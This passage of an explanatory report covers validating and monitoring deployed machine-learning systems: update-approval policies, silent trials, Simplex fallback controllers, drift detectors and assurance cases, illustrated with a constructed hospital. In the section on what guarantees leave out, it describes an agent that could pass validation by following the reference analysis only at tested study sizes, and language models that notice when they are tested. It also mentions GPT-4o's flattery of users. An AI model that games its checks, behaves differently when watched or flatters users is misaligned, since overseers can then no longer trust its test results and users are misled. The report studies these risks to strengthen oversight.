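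In the first simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each update. Every two updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. This could happen unintentionally if developers kept simplifying a product to make it cheaper, or repeatedly overfitted their training data. In the second simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between worsening and improving. The table shows the sensitivity of the model in use at the end.

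| Each update is compared with | Steady decline (from 78.8%) | Improvement, then ups and downs (from 69.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| The current version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update with the current version allowed the slow decline. Comparing it with the first version prevented that decline, but once the product had improved, updates could lose most of the gains and still pass. Comparing it with every approved version worked in both simulations. This policy also limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of 15 rounds.

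Good updates take longer to get approved under the stricter policy. In a simulation where every proposed model was four points better than the current one, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% with the strict policy and 77.1% when updates only had to match the current version. Sensitivity ended at about 80% under both policies.

Feng and colleagues concluded that their policies could not limit errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggested that experts carry out a full analysis every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. Continual validation can offer a lifetime guarantee because its validator can simulate as many studies as it needs, whereas a hospital has to wait for new patients.

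Suppose the hypothetical hospital runs each new model silently on 600 patients admitted after the freeze, and divides a lifetime error budget of 5% among its updates in proportion to 1/*r*², where *r* is the update's number. If the first update has no failures, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.58%. If the twentieth update, five years later, also has no failures, the limit is 1.6%. To lower that limit to 0.58%, the hospital would need about 1,630 patients without a failure, which is nearly nine months of admissions.

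Retraining once a year would ease the problem. The fifth annual update could be tested on 2,400 patients, and a perfect record would give a limit of 0.28%. The ward would use an older model between updates, but this is probably worthwhile if the newer models are only slightly better.

These approval policies also assume that patients stay much the same. Feng and colleagues simulated a setting in which the better of two models kept changing. Their strict policy approved updates that looked good only at the time, and average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) likewise points out that earlier methods control the error rate only if the data come from the same distribution throughout, which is not the case on a ward where the tool's own alerts change who deteriorates.

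### What the guarantees leave out

The theorem behind continual validation covers only the simulated scenarios. If these all involve 24, 36 or 48 volunteers, an agent could pass by following the reference analysis for studies of those sizes and declaring equivalence for every other size. Sun and colleagues therefore suggest adding scenarios drawn at random after each freeze. In a further experiment, random scenarios led the validator to reject twelve updates that raised the error rate at other study sizes. The agent still reached 79% of the attainable power.

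The researchers also tested the approved drug analysts on 690 scenarios that no approval method had used. The error rate was at most 5% in at least 666 of them and never rose above 5.8%. In all the exceptions, volunteers' decisions to drop out depended on their measurements. This is reassuring about moderate departures from the scenarios used for approval, but the researchers devised the 690 scenarios too, so the test doesn't cover situations they didn't think of.

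Testing on simulated studies also assumes that the agent cannot tell them from real ones. This is doubtful for current language models, since the UK AI Security Institute has found that they often consider whether they are being tested. The drug analyst largely avoids the problem because fixed code computes every result and the language model only chooses among permitted steps. The validator can therefore test the worst case, a rule that declares equivalence whenever any permitted sequence of steps would. If that rule passes, developers can replace the language model without a new test. Without such restrictions, replacing the model can greatly increase errors. Sun and colleagues cite an agent whose error rate rose from 8.2% to 78% on one benchmark when its developers replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5 with the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5.

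Nobody can model how people respond to a chatbot as well as statisticians can model drug studies. OpenAI now instead has a candidate model answer messages from earlier real conversations, as its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* describes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the company tried this on four models with about 1.3 million conversations. Before looking at real usage of one of them, GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions of how often each kind of misbehaviour would occur. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports that the method did substantially better than simpler ones at predicting behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

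Replaying stored conversations through the GPT-4o update might well have revealed the flattery in its answers, if someone had been measuring it. But the users in those conversations were replying to an older model, so a replay cannot show what they would have written after a week of flattery, or whether they would have come to rely on it. Only real use can show that, which is one reason to release an update in stages.

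An error budget only protects against faults that someone has defined. Before OpenAI's April 2025 release, the only warning sign was the testers' unease. OpenAI could have postponed the release until someone had turned that unease into a test. Giving testers a veto would block some good updates, because a changed tone can feel wrong simply by being unfamiliar. For the test, reviewers could have compared a few hundred answers from the old and new versions without knowing which was which, and counted how often each version agreed with a bad idea. Such a test was feasible at the time, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

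The constructed hospital could do the same during a trial of a new model. If a nurse says that the model "picks the wrong patients", the developers can pull those patients' records, find out what they have in common, and add a test for that pattern to the permanent update check. If an update must pass every test, adding one cannot make it easier for a bad update to get through, but it will sometimes stop a good one.

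## How to watch and limit a working system

An update check covers only the faults that someone has written a test for. Other faults appear once people use the system, so the hospital needs to introduce each version gradually, notice when it goes wrong, and limit the harm it can do in the meantime.

### From silent running to full use

The most cautious first step is shadow use, also called a silent trial. The system runs on live cases, but the people treating the patients do not see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one in Toronto, for a model that used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which had an obstruction that would need surgery. On stored images, the model had an AUC of 0.90. In the silent trial, on 523 kidneys, its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and it classed every kidney as obstructed.

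The main cause of the fault was the file format. The training images were JPEGs, and the new ones were PNGs. The new patients were also younger, and the obstructed kidney was more often the right one, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. Converting the new images to JPEG raised it to about 0.85, and a retrained version of the model reached about 0.91 in a second silent trial. More testing on the original images would not have revealed the fault, because they all had the same format.

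Shadow use can also show how many alerts staff would have received, but not what they would have done about them. A few ordinary weeks may include none of the hardest cases, so *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for tests on deliberately difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal, before the next stage. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a review that found no clear guidelines for silent trials and large differences in how researchers run them.

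The next step is a small supervised release. In the constructed hospital, one ward might receive alerts on day shifts while a senior nurse watches how colleagues respond. Staff can then discover that alerts arrive too slowly or are easy to overlook, as happened in Penda's first month. Rare failures will probably not show up, since seeing no failures in 50 patients only rules out failure rates above about 6%.

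A wider release adds night shifts, more patients and other sites, and sites can differ a great deal. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of the second version of Epic's sepsis model at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. The score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one system and 37 at another. With a threshold of 37, the first system would have missed more than 40% of its cases.

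If a release goes badly, the hospital can roll back to the previous version or switch the tool off. Rolling back requires the old version to still be available. The four health systems kept the first sepsis model running silently after they switched to the second, which let researchers compare both on the same patients and would have made a rollback easier. If the problem stops after a rollback, the new version probably caused it, and if it continues, the cause may be a change in the patients or staff. The hospital should decide beforehand who may order a rollback, including overnight.

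### The Simplex architecture

OpenAI's rollback took about a day, but a car heading for an obstacle needs a fallback that takes over within a fraction of a second. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, combines a capable controller that nobody can prove safe, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this architecture to a driving instructor's car, with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

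Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, uses sorting to explain the principle. Engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They give the fast program a time limit and let it only reorder the items in a list, not change, add or delete them. A quick check then shows whether the list is in order. If it is not, or if time runs out, the slow program sorts it, so the final list is correct whatever errors the fast program makes.

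Engineers often cannot tell whether a steering command is correct, but they can check whether the simple controller could still rescue the vehicle afterwards. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, call a state recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system safe from there on. Let *h*(*x*) measure how far state *x* lies inside the recoverable region, and let *λ*(*x*) be the most that *h* could fall before the next check, whatever the learning controller does. The decision module follows two rules:

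- switch to the simple controller if *h*(*x*) < *λ*(*x*)
- switch back if *h*(*x*) > *mλ*(*x*), where *m* is greater than 1

The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching between controllers. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) notes that such switching can make a system unstable even when each controller is stable by itself.

In a constructed example, a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the simple controller brakes at 5 m/s². The car needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, so *h* is the distance to the obstacle minus 40 metres. The module checks every tenth of a second. In the worst case, the learning controller accelerates at 3 m/s² until the next check, which uses about 3.2 metres of the spare distance. The module must therefore switch to the simple controller when the obstacle is less than about 43.2 metres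 away.

This rule works only if the model behind it is accurate. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres to stop. If it starts braking at 43 metres, it hits the obstacle at about 27 km/h. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that physical failures can also change how a system behaves, so that the original design no longer works. The sensors must be accurate too, since overestimating the distance by five metres uses up more than the whole margin. The module also needs enough time, because the car travels another ten metres if the check takes half a second.

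*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) states such assumptions for a car whose safety layer detects obstacles by laser. The guarantee holds only if the sensors and brakes work, the car is moving slowly enough to stop in time, and obstacles stand still or move away. It would not cover a woman walking across the road, as in Tempe.

The guarantee makes the car overly cautious. In the earlier design that Bansal and colleagues improve on, the car could stop for an obstacle in the next lane. Their safety layer uses the learning system's lane detection to decide whether an obstacle matters. Safety standards normally prohibit relying on learned components in this way, but Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds as long as lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other. The guarantee covers only cases where obstacle detection fails and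 lane detection works. If both fail, the new design can be riskier than the earlier one. In their driving simulations, one neural network supplied both outputs, so it is doubtful how independent their failures would be.

According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed Simplex for testing new controllers safely and updating them during operation. This makes it attractive for systems that learn. The safety proof does not depend on the learning controller, so it covers future versions of that controller as long as the rest of the system stays the same.

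The constructed hospital could borrow the idea by keeping a fixed rule, such as an alert for any breathing rate of 25 or more breaths a minute, and letting the learning tool add alerts but never cancel those the rule produces. Nurses would then still get the rule's alerts with every future version of the tool, provided they enter the readings. The protection is weaker than in a car, because a ward has no equivalent of pulling over and stopping. A bad version could also add so many false alarms that nurses respond more slowly to all alerts.

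### Runtime assurance for foundation models

Foundation models are large, general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Engineers increasingly use them in robots, drones and vehicles. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for these systems. It treats full verification of general-purpose models as a distant goal and proposes limiting their authority with a Simplex architecture instead. In this architecture, a shield can reject or modify a single dangerous action. If that is not enough, a simple controller takes over and might make a drone hover, for example.

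A monitor cannot use a neural network's internal numbers to enforce a rule such as "keep two metres from people", so Zheng and colleagues want the system to translate what it perceives into explicit objects and relations. If this translation leaves out a pedestrian, the monitor will find no violation. Some properties cannot be monitored because they depend on the future or on hidden physical states, or because checking them takes too long. Testing can help engineers choose thresholds, such as how much uncertainty to accept, but these thresholds do not provide a formal guarantee.

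The agenda names four open problems:

- turning vague requirements, such as "maintain a safe distance", into specifications that a machine can check
- keeping the translation between the physical world, the neural network and the explicit description accurate
- combining proofs, test results and operating records into a claim about the whole system
- keeping that claim valid, and certifiable, while the model and its surroundings change

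Zheng and colleagues also call for research on predictive handoff, which would prepare people before they have to take control. Simplex has long been used with conventional controllers, but it is still unknown how well the whole proposal would work with foundation models.

### Detecting drift

Simplex needs a precise definition of danger and a model that predicts it a moment ahead. Hospitals have neither for a prediction tool that slowly gets worse, but they can use a drift monitor, which compares recent data with data from a reference period. The monitor can track the tool's inputs (such as patients' ages), its outputs (such as the share of patients flagged), or its errors. Errors are the most informative, but the monitor can count them only once outcomes are known.

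One common detector is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Let *xₜ* be the figure for week *t*, *μ* its usual level, and *k* an allowance for normal fluctuation. The detector keeps a running total,

*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ₋₁* + *xₜ* − *μ* − *k*)

and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. Ordinary weeks bring the total back towards zero, while a lasting increase adds up even if no single week stands out.

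Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts from Epic's first sepsis model around the time COVID-19 arrived. The table applies two constructed detectors to their figures, and both take 9% as the usual level. The totals are in percentage points and restart at zero after an alarm.

| Start of week, in days from the first COVID-19 case | Patients with an alert | Cautious detector (*k* = 1, alarm above 4) | Sensitive detector (*k* = 0, alarm above 1.5) |
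|---|---|---|---|
| −28 | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| −21 | 9% | 0 | 1 |
| −14 | 10% | 0 | 2, alarm |
| −7 | 9% | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 9% | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 11% | 1 | 2, alarm |
| 14 | 15% | 6, alarm | 6, alarm |

The cautious detector raises its alarm about three weeks after the first COVID-19 case. The sensitive one detects the change a week earlier, but it also raises a false alarm before the first case. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, because nurses had reported that there were too many. The cautious detector would have raised its alarm only days before that pause, and a single hospital's figures fluctuate more than an average over 24 hospitals.

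False alarms also increase with the number of detectors. A hospital with 20 detectors that each raise one false alarm every two years has to investigate ten a year. If staff learn to ignore the alarms, the monitoring is of little use.

Even a correct alarm shows only that something has changed. Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and more of them may have needed an alert. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure whether the model had become less accurate, but the extra alerts were a burden on nurses either way. An alarm is a reason to find out which part of the hospital's claim about the tool no longer holds.

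### A model that was weak from the start

A drift monitor compares a system with its own past, so it cannot detect a fault that was there from the beginning. The first version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, had such a fault at the University of Michigan. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* examined 38,455 hospital stays there and found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709 of 2,552), and only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Its alert rate could have stayed at 18% for years without setting off a drift monitor.

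According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the gap arose because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition, one less useful to hospitals and patients. Results also varied widely in other outside evaluations of the tool's first version, for which *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

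Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the two versions using 227,091 hospital encounters. Across the four health systems, the second version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the first version's from 0.65 to 0.84. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the second version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first.

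This is a clear improvement, but staff would still have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that develops within the next 12 hours. The study also leaves out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system, because those patients became septic within their first hour without a blood count, and the model gives no reliable score before then. The study does not show whether fewer patients died. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version. It is hard to say how typical this is because *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

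### What monitors miss

Some outcomes never reach the records. Wong, Currey and colleagues could count a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so a case that both the model and the doctors missed did not count as an error. Other outcomes are recorded late, such as a death after the patient has gone home, and successful treatment prevents some of the outcomes that would have shown an alert was right.

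An average can hide harm to a small group. Suppose 60 patients deteriorate each quarter in the constructed hospital, six of whom speak little English. If the tool's sensitivity for those six falls from 80% to 60%, its overall sensitivity falls by only two percentage points. The tool would miss about one more patient per quarter, a change no detector could distinguish from chance. Across 50 such hospitals, it would miss about 60 more patients per quarter, so someone needs to pool the hospitals' data by group.

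Monitors also track only what someone has chosen to measure, which for GPT-4o did not include sycophancy. The hospital can look for unmeasured failures by having doctors read a few random patient records each month, including records of patients for whom the tool raised no alert.

A person who serves as the fallback may lose skill while the software works well, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggests. The simple controller in a Simplex architecture, by contrast, stays as engineers verified it. As the person's skill fades, the recoverable region in the switching rule shrinks. Ten seconds' warning might be enough for someone who drives every day but too little for someone who has not steered for months. A hospital therefore has to base the handover on how quickly its staff currently respond in drills without the tool.

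### Reports from people

At Michigan, nurses' complaints led to action. People notice things that nobody thought to measure, and they can also report near misses, in which a failure did no harm. In the constructed hospital example, an alert that came an hour late for a patient who recovered anyway is a near miss, and it may reveal a fault that could later kill another patient.

Counting reports is less informative than reading them, because the number depends on three things:

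reports = failures × share that people notice × share of those that they report

Suppose the tool misses 12 patients in one quarter and staff report nine of these cases. A year later it misses 20 in a quarter, and staff report five. Reports have fallen by almost half, although failures have risen by two thirds. Staff may be reporting less because the form takes too long, because nothing happened after earlier reports, because they fear blame, or because they now see missed patients as normal.

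The same uncertainty affects national figures. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reports of harmful events for 5.2% of the AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023, and recalls of 5.8%. Both rates are lower than for comparable devices without AI. AI devices may be safer, but their failures may also be harder to notice. For example, a missing alert is less obvious than a broken pump, so it may go unreported. It is also unclear how well the FDA's database captures the problems of AI devices, according to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted its reports into 27 main categories of device problem, one of which is specifically for software. A tool that runs as designed but predicts badly for some patients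 may not fit any category well.

The hospital can compare the number of reports with the number of failures that doctors find in randomly selected records. If reports fall and the failures in the records do not, staff are reporting a smaller share of failures. The hospital can also check where reports come from, since a ward or night shift that never reports is more likely to have unreported problems than to have none.

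Overrides, in which staff reject the tool's advice, are easier to count because the software can log them. But a falling override rate is also ambiguous, because the advice may have improved or nurses may have stopped checking it. To find out which, a doctor can review a sample of the alerts that nurses accepted and count how many they should have rejected.

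## How to keep the safety argument current

A change in override rates or alert counts matters if it undermines one of the hospital's reasons for trusting the tool. The hospital can check this only if it has written those reasons down. It can do so in an assurance case, often called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Standards and regulations require such cases in industries including rail signalling, nuclear power and defence, and there is interest in using them for medical devices (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024, *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*).

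### The parts of an assurance case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a system. Evidence, such as test results, establishes facts that bear on the claim. An argument is the reasoning that shows why the evidence supports the claim. Most arguments also rest on assumptions, which people accept without further evidence.

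A defeater is a reason why the case might fail. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds, illustrated here with the constructed hospital:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, for example that the tool misses patients with a particular kidney disease.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, for example that the test records come from a hospital with younger patients.
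- An undercutting defeater is a gap in the reasoning. For example, doctors may arrive in time, but earlier treatment may not help these patients.

The hospital's top claim is that the tool, with January's model, is acceptable for adult patients on the two medical wards until the end of March. A small illustrative safety case supports this claim with three sub-claims. The table shows which version, users and conditions each piece of evidence depends on.

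| Sub-claim | Evidence | Version | Users and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: the tool flags at least 75% of patients who deteriorate | Test on 12,000 stored admissions | January's model and threshold | Patients similar to those in the records |
| Staff response: a doctor reaches flagged patients within 90 minutes of the first abnormal readings | Timed records of alerts from October to December | Any version that raises about as many alerts | Trained nurses, three per ward at night |
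| Patient outcome: fewer patients come to serious harm than without alerts | Joint trial with other hospitals | Any version that flags much the same patients | Doctors who arrive about as quickly as in the trial |

The argument is that alerts helped patients in the trial and should keep helping as long as the ward works much as the trial wards did. The sub-claims about the model and the staff are the reasons to think the trial's result still applies. One assumption is that nurses take patients' readings on schedule.

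### Two changes to the ward

*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), a presentation from NASA's Ames Research Center, describes the traditional assurance case as static. Engineers write it to get a system approved, and under this approach, if they have to change the argument once the system is in operation, the argument was invalid from the start. This standard does not suit a tool that developers retrain every quarter, so the hospital needs a case that it can revise in parts.

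Suppose that in April the developers release a retrained model and, separately, managers cut the night shift from three nurses per ward to two. The table shows what each change would do by itself. A claim "lapses" when its evidence no longer supports it, although it may still be true.

| Sub-claim | Retrained model | Two night nurses instead of three |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Lapses until April's model passes its own test | Survives |
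| Staff response | Needs a targeted test: how many alerts does April's model raise? | Lapses for nights, survives for days |
| Patient outcome | Needs a targeted test: do both models flag much the same patients? | Lapses for nights, survives for days |

The update check supplies new evidence about the retrained model's accuracy, and a silent run shows how many alerts to expect. If April's model raises about as many alerts as January's, the timed records of nurses' responses still apply. If it raises 50% more, the hospital has to time those responses again. The hospital doesn't need a new trial as long as the two models flag nearly the same patients.

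The staffing cut is easier to miss because it doesn't change the software and so triggers no update check. But the hospital's evidence about night shifts comes from wards with three nurses, and it has none for wards with two. The hospital therefore needs revalidation, meaning renewed validation after a change in the system, its users or its setting.

The claim about staff may well be true. If the bedside monitors write readings into the record within five minutes and the doctor takes at most 30 minutes to arrive, nurses have 90 − 5 − 30 = 55 minutes to respond to an alert. Two nurses might manage that on most nights. The hospital could try the new rota for a few weeks with a third nurse on call, and time the responses. Until it has the results, its top claim covers only the day shifts.

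### Measurements tied to claims

The hospital may not hear about every change, so it also needs measurements that show when a claim has stopped being true. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, calls these measurements safety performance indicators (SPIs) (UL, 2023). Each SPI has a threshold and is attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measured figure crosses the threshold, the claim has failed. Because the claim is identified in advance, staff know which one is affected, whereas after a drift monitor's alarm they still have to work out what the change means.

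*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that UL 4600 requires two types of indicator. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as deaths after a late visit. Leading indicators are meant to give warning before serious harm occurs. In the hypothetical hospital, a leading indicator could be the share of night alerts for which a doctor arrives within 90 minutes, with a threshold of 95%. When developers assess a software update, the standard also requires them to consider whether the indicators need updating.

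A claim can fail without its indicator crossing the threshold. For example, the threshold may allow one visit in twenty to be late, but the late visits may all be to patients who speak little English. A large safety case also contains too many claims to give each one an indicator.

Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs" to find such gaps. One detects losses that occur even though no lower-level indicator had crossed its threshold. If a patient on the ward dies after a late visit in a month when every leading indicator was within its limit, the hospital should look for a better indicator as well as the cause of the delay. This check only works after a loss has occurred, and Ratiu and colleagues present their meta-SPIs as an incomplete starting point.

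### Evidence that expires

Several proposals from 2026 would make it more systematic to work out what a change affects. The most detailed is by Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a framework for deciding whether an AI system may operate. It includes a register in which each piece of evidence has an owner, a date for review and, if necessary, an expiry date. The entry also records the exact configuration that testers used, including the model, prompts, tools, data and workflow, and how strongly the evidence depends on each part. When a part changes, staff look up the consequence:

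| Size of the change | If the part is critical to the evidence | If the part is relevant to it | If the part is peripheral to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor change | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Major change | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. "Retest" means nobody may base a new decision on the evidence until the test is repeated, and the existing approval can rely on it only until a set deadline. If evidence is "invalid", the claim it supports becomes unresolved. In the hospital's case, thoroughly retraining the model is a major change, and the test on stored admissions depends critically on the model, so that test result becomes invalid. The timed records depend on the model less directly, so they need a retest. Srivastava's list of parts is mostly technical, so the hospital would probably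 have to enter night staffing under "workflow".

The register saves work because only the evidence that depends on what changed is affected. In Srivastava's worked example, a customer-service agent that can issue refunds, a major model update invalidates one of four pieces of evidence. Another needs retesting, a third needs review, and the fourth is unaffected. Srivastava acknowledges that the table doesn't add up small changes. Twenty patches could each have "no effect" on relevant evidence but together alter the system considerably, so he advises organisations to set a limit on accumulated change. The refund agent and all its numbers are invented, and Srivastava states that nobody has validated any part of R-BED empirically.

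Lee and colleagues' continuous-evolution pattern is a reusable safety argument for systems that keep changing. Its top claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". Developers support this claim by showing that they followed a change-control procedure, that the new version is not significantly worse than the old one on safety benchmarks, and that the safety performance indicators are within limits set in advance. They also include records of who approved the update.

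Before comparing a new version of the model with the old one, a hospital should decide how large a loss in performance it can accept, then require evidence that the real loss is smaller. Finding no statistically significant difference is not enough. Suppose January's model flags 48 of the 60 patients who deteriorate in one quarter, and April's flags 42 of 60 in the next. Sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 70%, but with so few patients the difference would not be significant in a standard statistical test. Testing fewer patients would make a real loss even harder to detect. The hospital should also compare each new version with earlier versions as well as the latest one, because small losses can add up. Lee and colleagues' case study, of software for assessing government tenders, uses a different pattern, so their paper does not test the continuous-evolution pattern.

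*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists changes that can mean a safety claim about a robot or other physically acting system no longer holds, even without an obvious failure. These include retraining, recalibrated sensors, new tools, new users and new rules about who has authority. For each change that could affect safety, engineers would carry out a change-impact analysis to trace which claims, assumptions and tests it affects. A minor change might need only a targeted test, while a change to the robot's body or core behaviour might require a new evaluation of the whole system. Because the list covers people as well as software, it is more useful for cases like the staffing cut. But the framework it belongs to is drawn from a literature survey and leaves engineers to decide which changes are minor.

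Armed forces have a particular interest in such methods because they keep vehicles and aircraft for decades but may need to update the software within days. In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) call for incremental certification, in which a change to one module reopens only the arguments it affects. They have not yet demonstrated this but plan to do so between 2027 and 2029.

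### How a case can mislead

All these methods assume that somebody has identified the dependencies correctly. In the constructed hospital example, the claim about the model was kept after the staffing cut. But suppose that two nurses can take night readings only every four hours, whereas three took them every two hours. The model then works with older data and may miss patients it would previously have flagged. It was tested on stored admissions with night readings every two hours, but nobody listed that interval as a dependency. Under R-BED, evidence with no declared dependencies needs a retest after any change larger than a patch. That rule would not help here, because the entry does list other dependencies.

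People who write a safety case may also look mainly for evidence that they are right. Diemert and colleagues write that such confirmation bias in assurance cases has contributed to severe accidents. The risk is greater when developers argue for their own product, since they want it approved. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that UL 4600 even lets the creator of the safety case define what "safe" means, although the standard also contains long lists of issues to consider.

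A team can also end up writing the safety case instead of investigating the system. It could change "January" to "April" throughout the document, attach the latest test report and finish within an hour. The document would look current even though nobody had checked whether the nurses still respond in time.

### Looking for reasons to be wrong

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby designed the method in their manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020) partly to counter these problems. It requires a systematic search for defeaters and a record of how each was answered. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains that anyone reviewing a case can attach a doubt to any part of it, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here". That part then counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that relies on it, up to the top claim.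 The case stays incomplete until someone has investigated the doubt.

An investigation can end in three ways:

- The doubt is mistaken. The authors show why and keep the explanation for later reviewers who may have the same worry.
- The doubt is justified, and the authors have to change the argument or the system.
- The doubt is justified but the risk is insignificant, and the authors explicitly accept it.

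In the hypothetical hospital, a night nurse might object that the tool is only as current as the last readings. The claim about the model would then remain open until someone had compared its results using two-hourly and four-hourly night readings. The developers could simulate the four-hourly schedule by deleting every second night reading from the stored admissions. If sensitivity fell below 75%, the hospital would have to restore the old schedule or narrow its claim. Boeing could have similarly questioned its assumption that pilots would react immediately to heavy control forces.

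Doubts will also arise after release. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to the most advanced AI models, therefore proposes a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first. Without such a method, a hospital that lets any open doubt block the top claim could have to switch off a useful tool over a trivial objection. Someone also needs the authority to decide what happens to the tool while a doubt is being investigated.

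The method's success depends on who looks for defeaters. Developers who overlooked the reading schedule when they wrote the case may overlook it again when they review it, so nurses and outside reviewers should take part. Bloomfield and colleagues leave methods for systematic search to a separate document. Some researchers hold that answering a defeater only restores the confidence the argument had before the doubt was raised, while others hold that confidence should rise with each doubt resolved. The second view fits how people usually judge an argument that has survived criticism, but it would reward authors for raising and answering many easy objections.

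### Whether assurance cases improve safety

There is little empirical evidence that writing assurance cases makes systems safer. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners from several industries about how they gain confidence in a case. The most common methods were peer review, defeaters and checklists, so some practitioners already look for counterarguments. The practitioners distrusted methods that calculate a numerical level of confidence, with some reason. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce published examples of such calculations and mostly failed or got implausible results. The practitioners also mentioned extra work and poor guidance as obstacles. The interviewers recruited them through their own professional networks. The study covers only what practitioners do, so it cannot show whether their systems have fewer accidents.

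Many health organisations in England do not document their safety case in the first place. The National Health Service's clinical safety standards require a formal risk assessment for digital technology. Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* reports on a study that began in early 2025 and covers 14,747 deployments. More than 10,000 of them had no documented safety assurance, and in the median organisation only about a quarter were fully assured. According to BMJ Group, the researchers say that nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance. Some of the undocumented technology may be safe, and the study did not compare patient harm with and without assurance.

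Such a comparison would be difficult, because organisations that write careful cases are probably careful in other ways too. An experiment on reviewing would be easier. Researchers could plant known faults in several assurance cases, such as a missing dependency or a test on the wrong version, and randomly assign reviewers to search for defeaters or to use an ordinary checklist. Comparing how many faults each group found would at least show whether searching for defeaters helps people notice a bad argument.

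## How to organise regular reviews

An assurance case stays current only if people keep looking for reasons to doubt it and have the authority to act on what they find. A hospital can decide in advance who meets, how often, what they read and what they may change. *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles* (Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd et al., 2024) proposes a scheme for this, developed at the Dutch research organisation TNO. The Socio-Technical Feedback (SOTEF) loop consists of four linked cycles of decision and review that continue for as long as a system is in use. Its purpose is to keep military AI under meaningful human control, but most of it also applies outside the armed forces.

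### Four loops

Decisions in each outer loop set limits for the loops inside it, and experience travels the other way.

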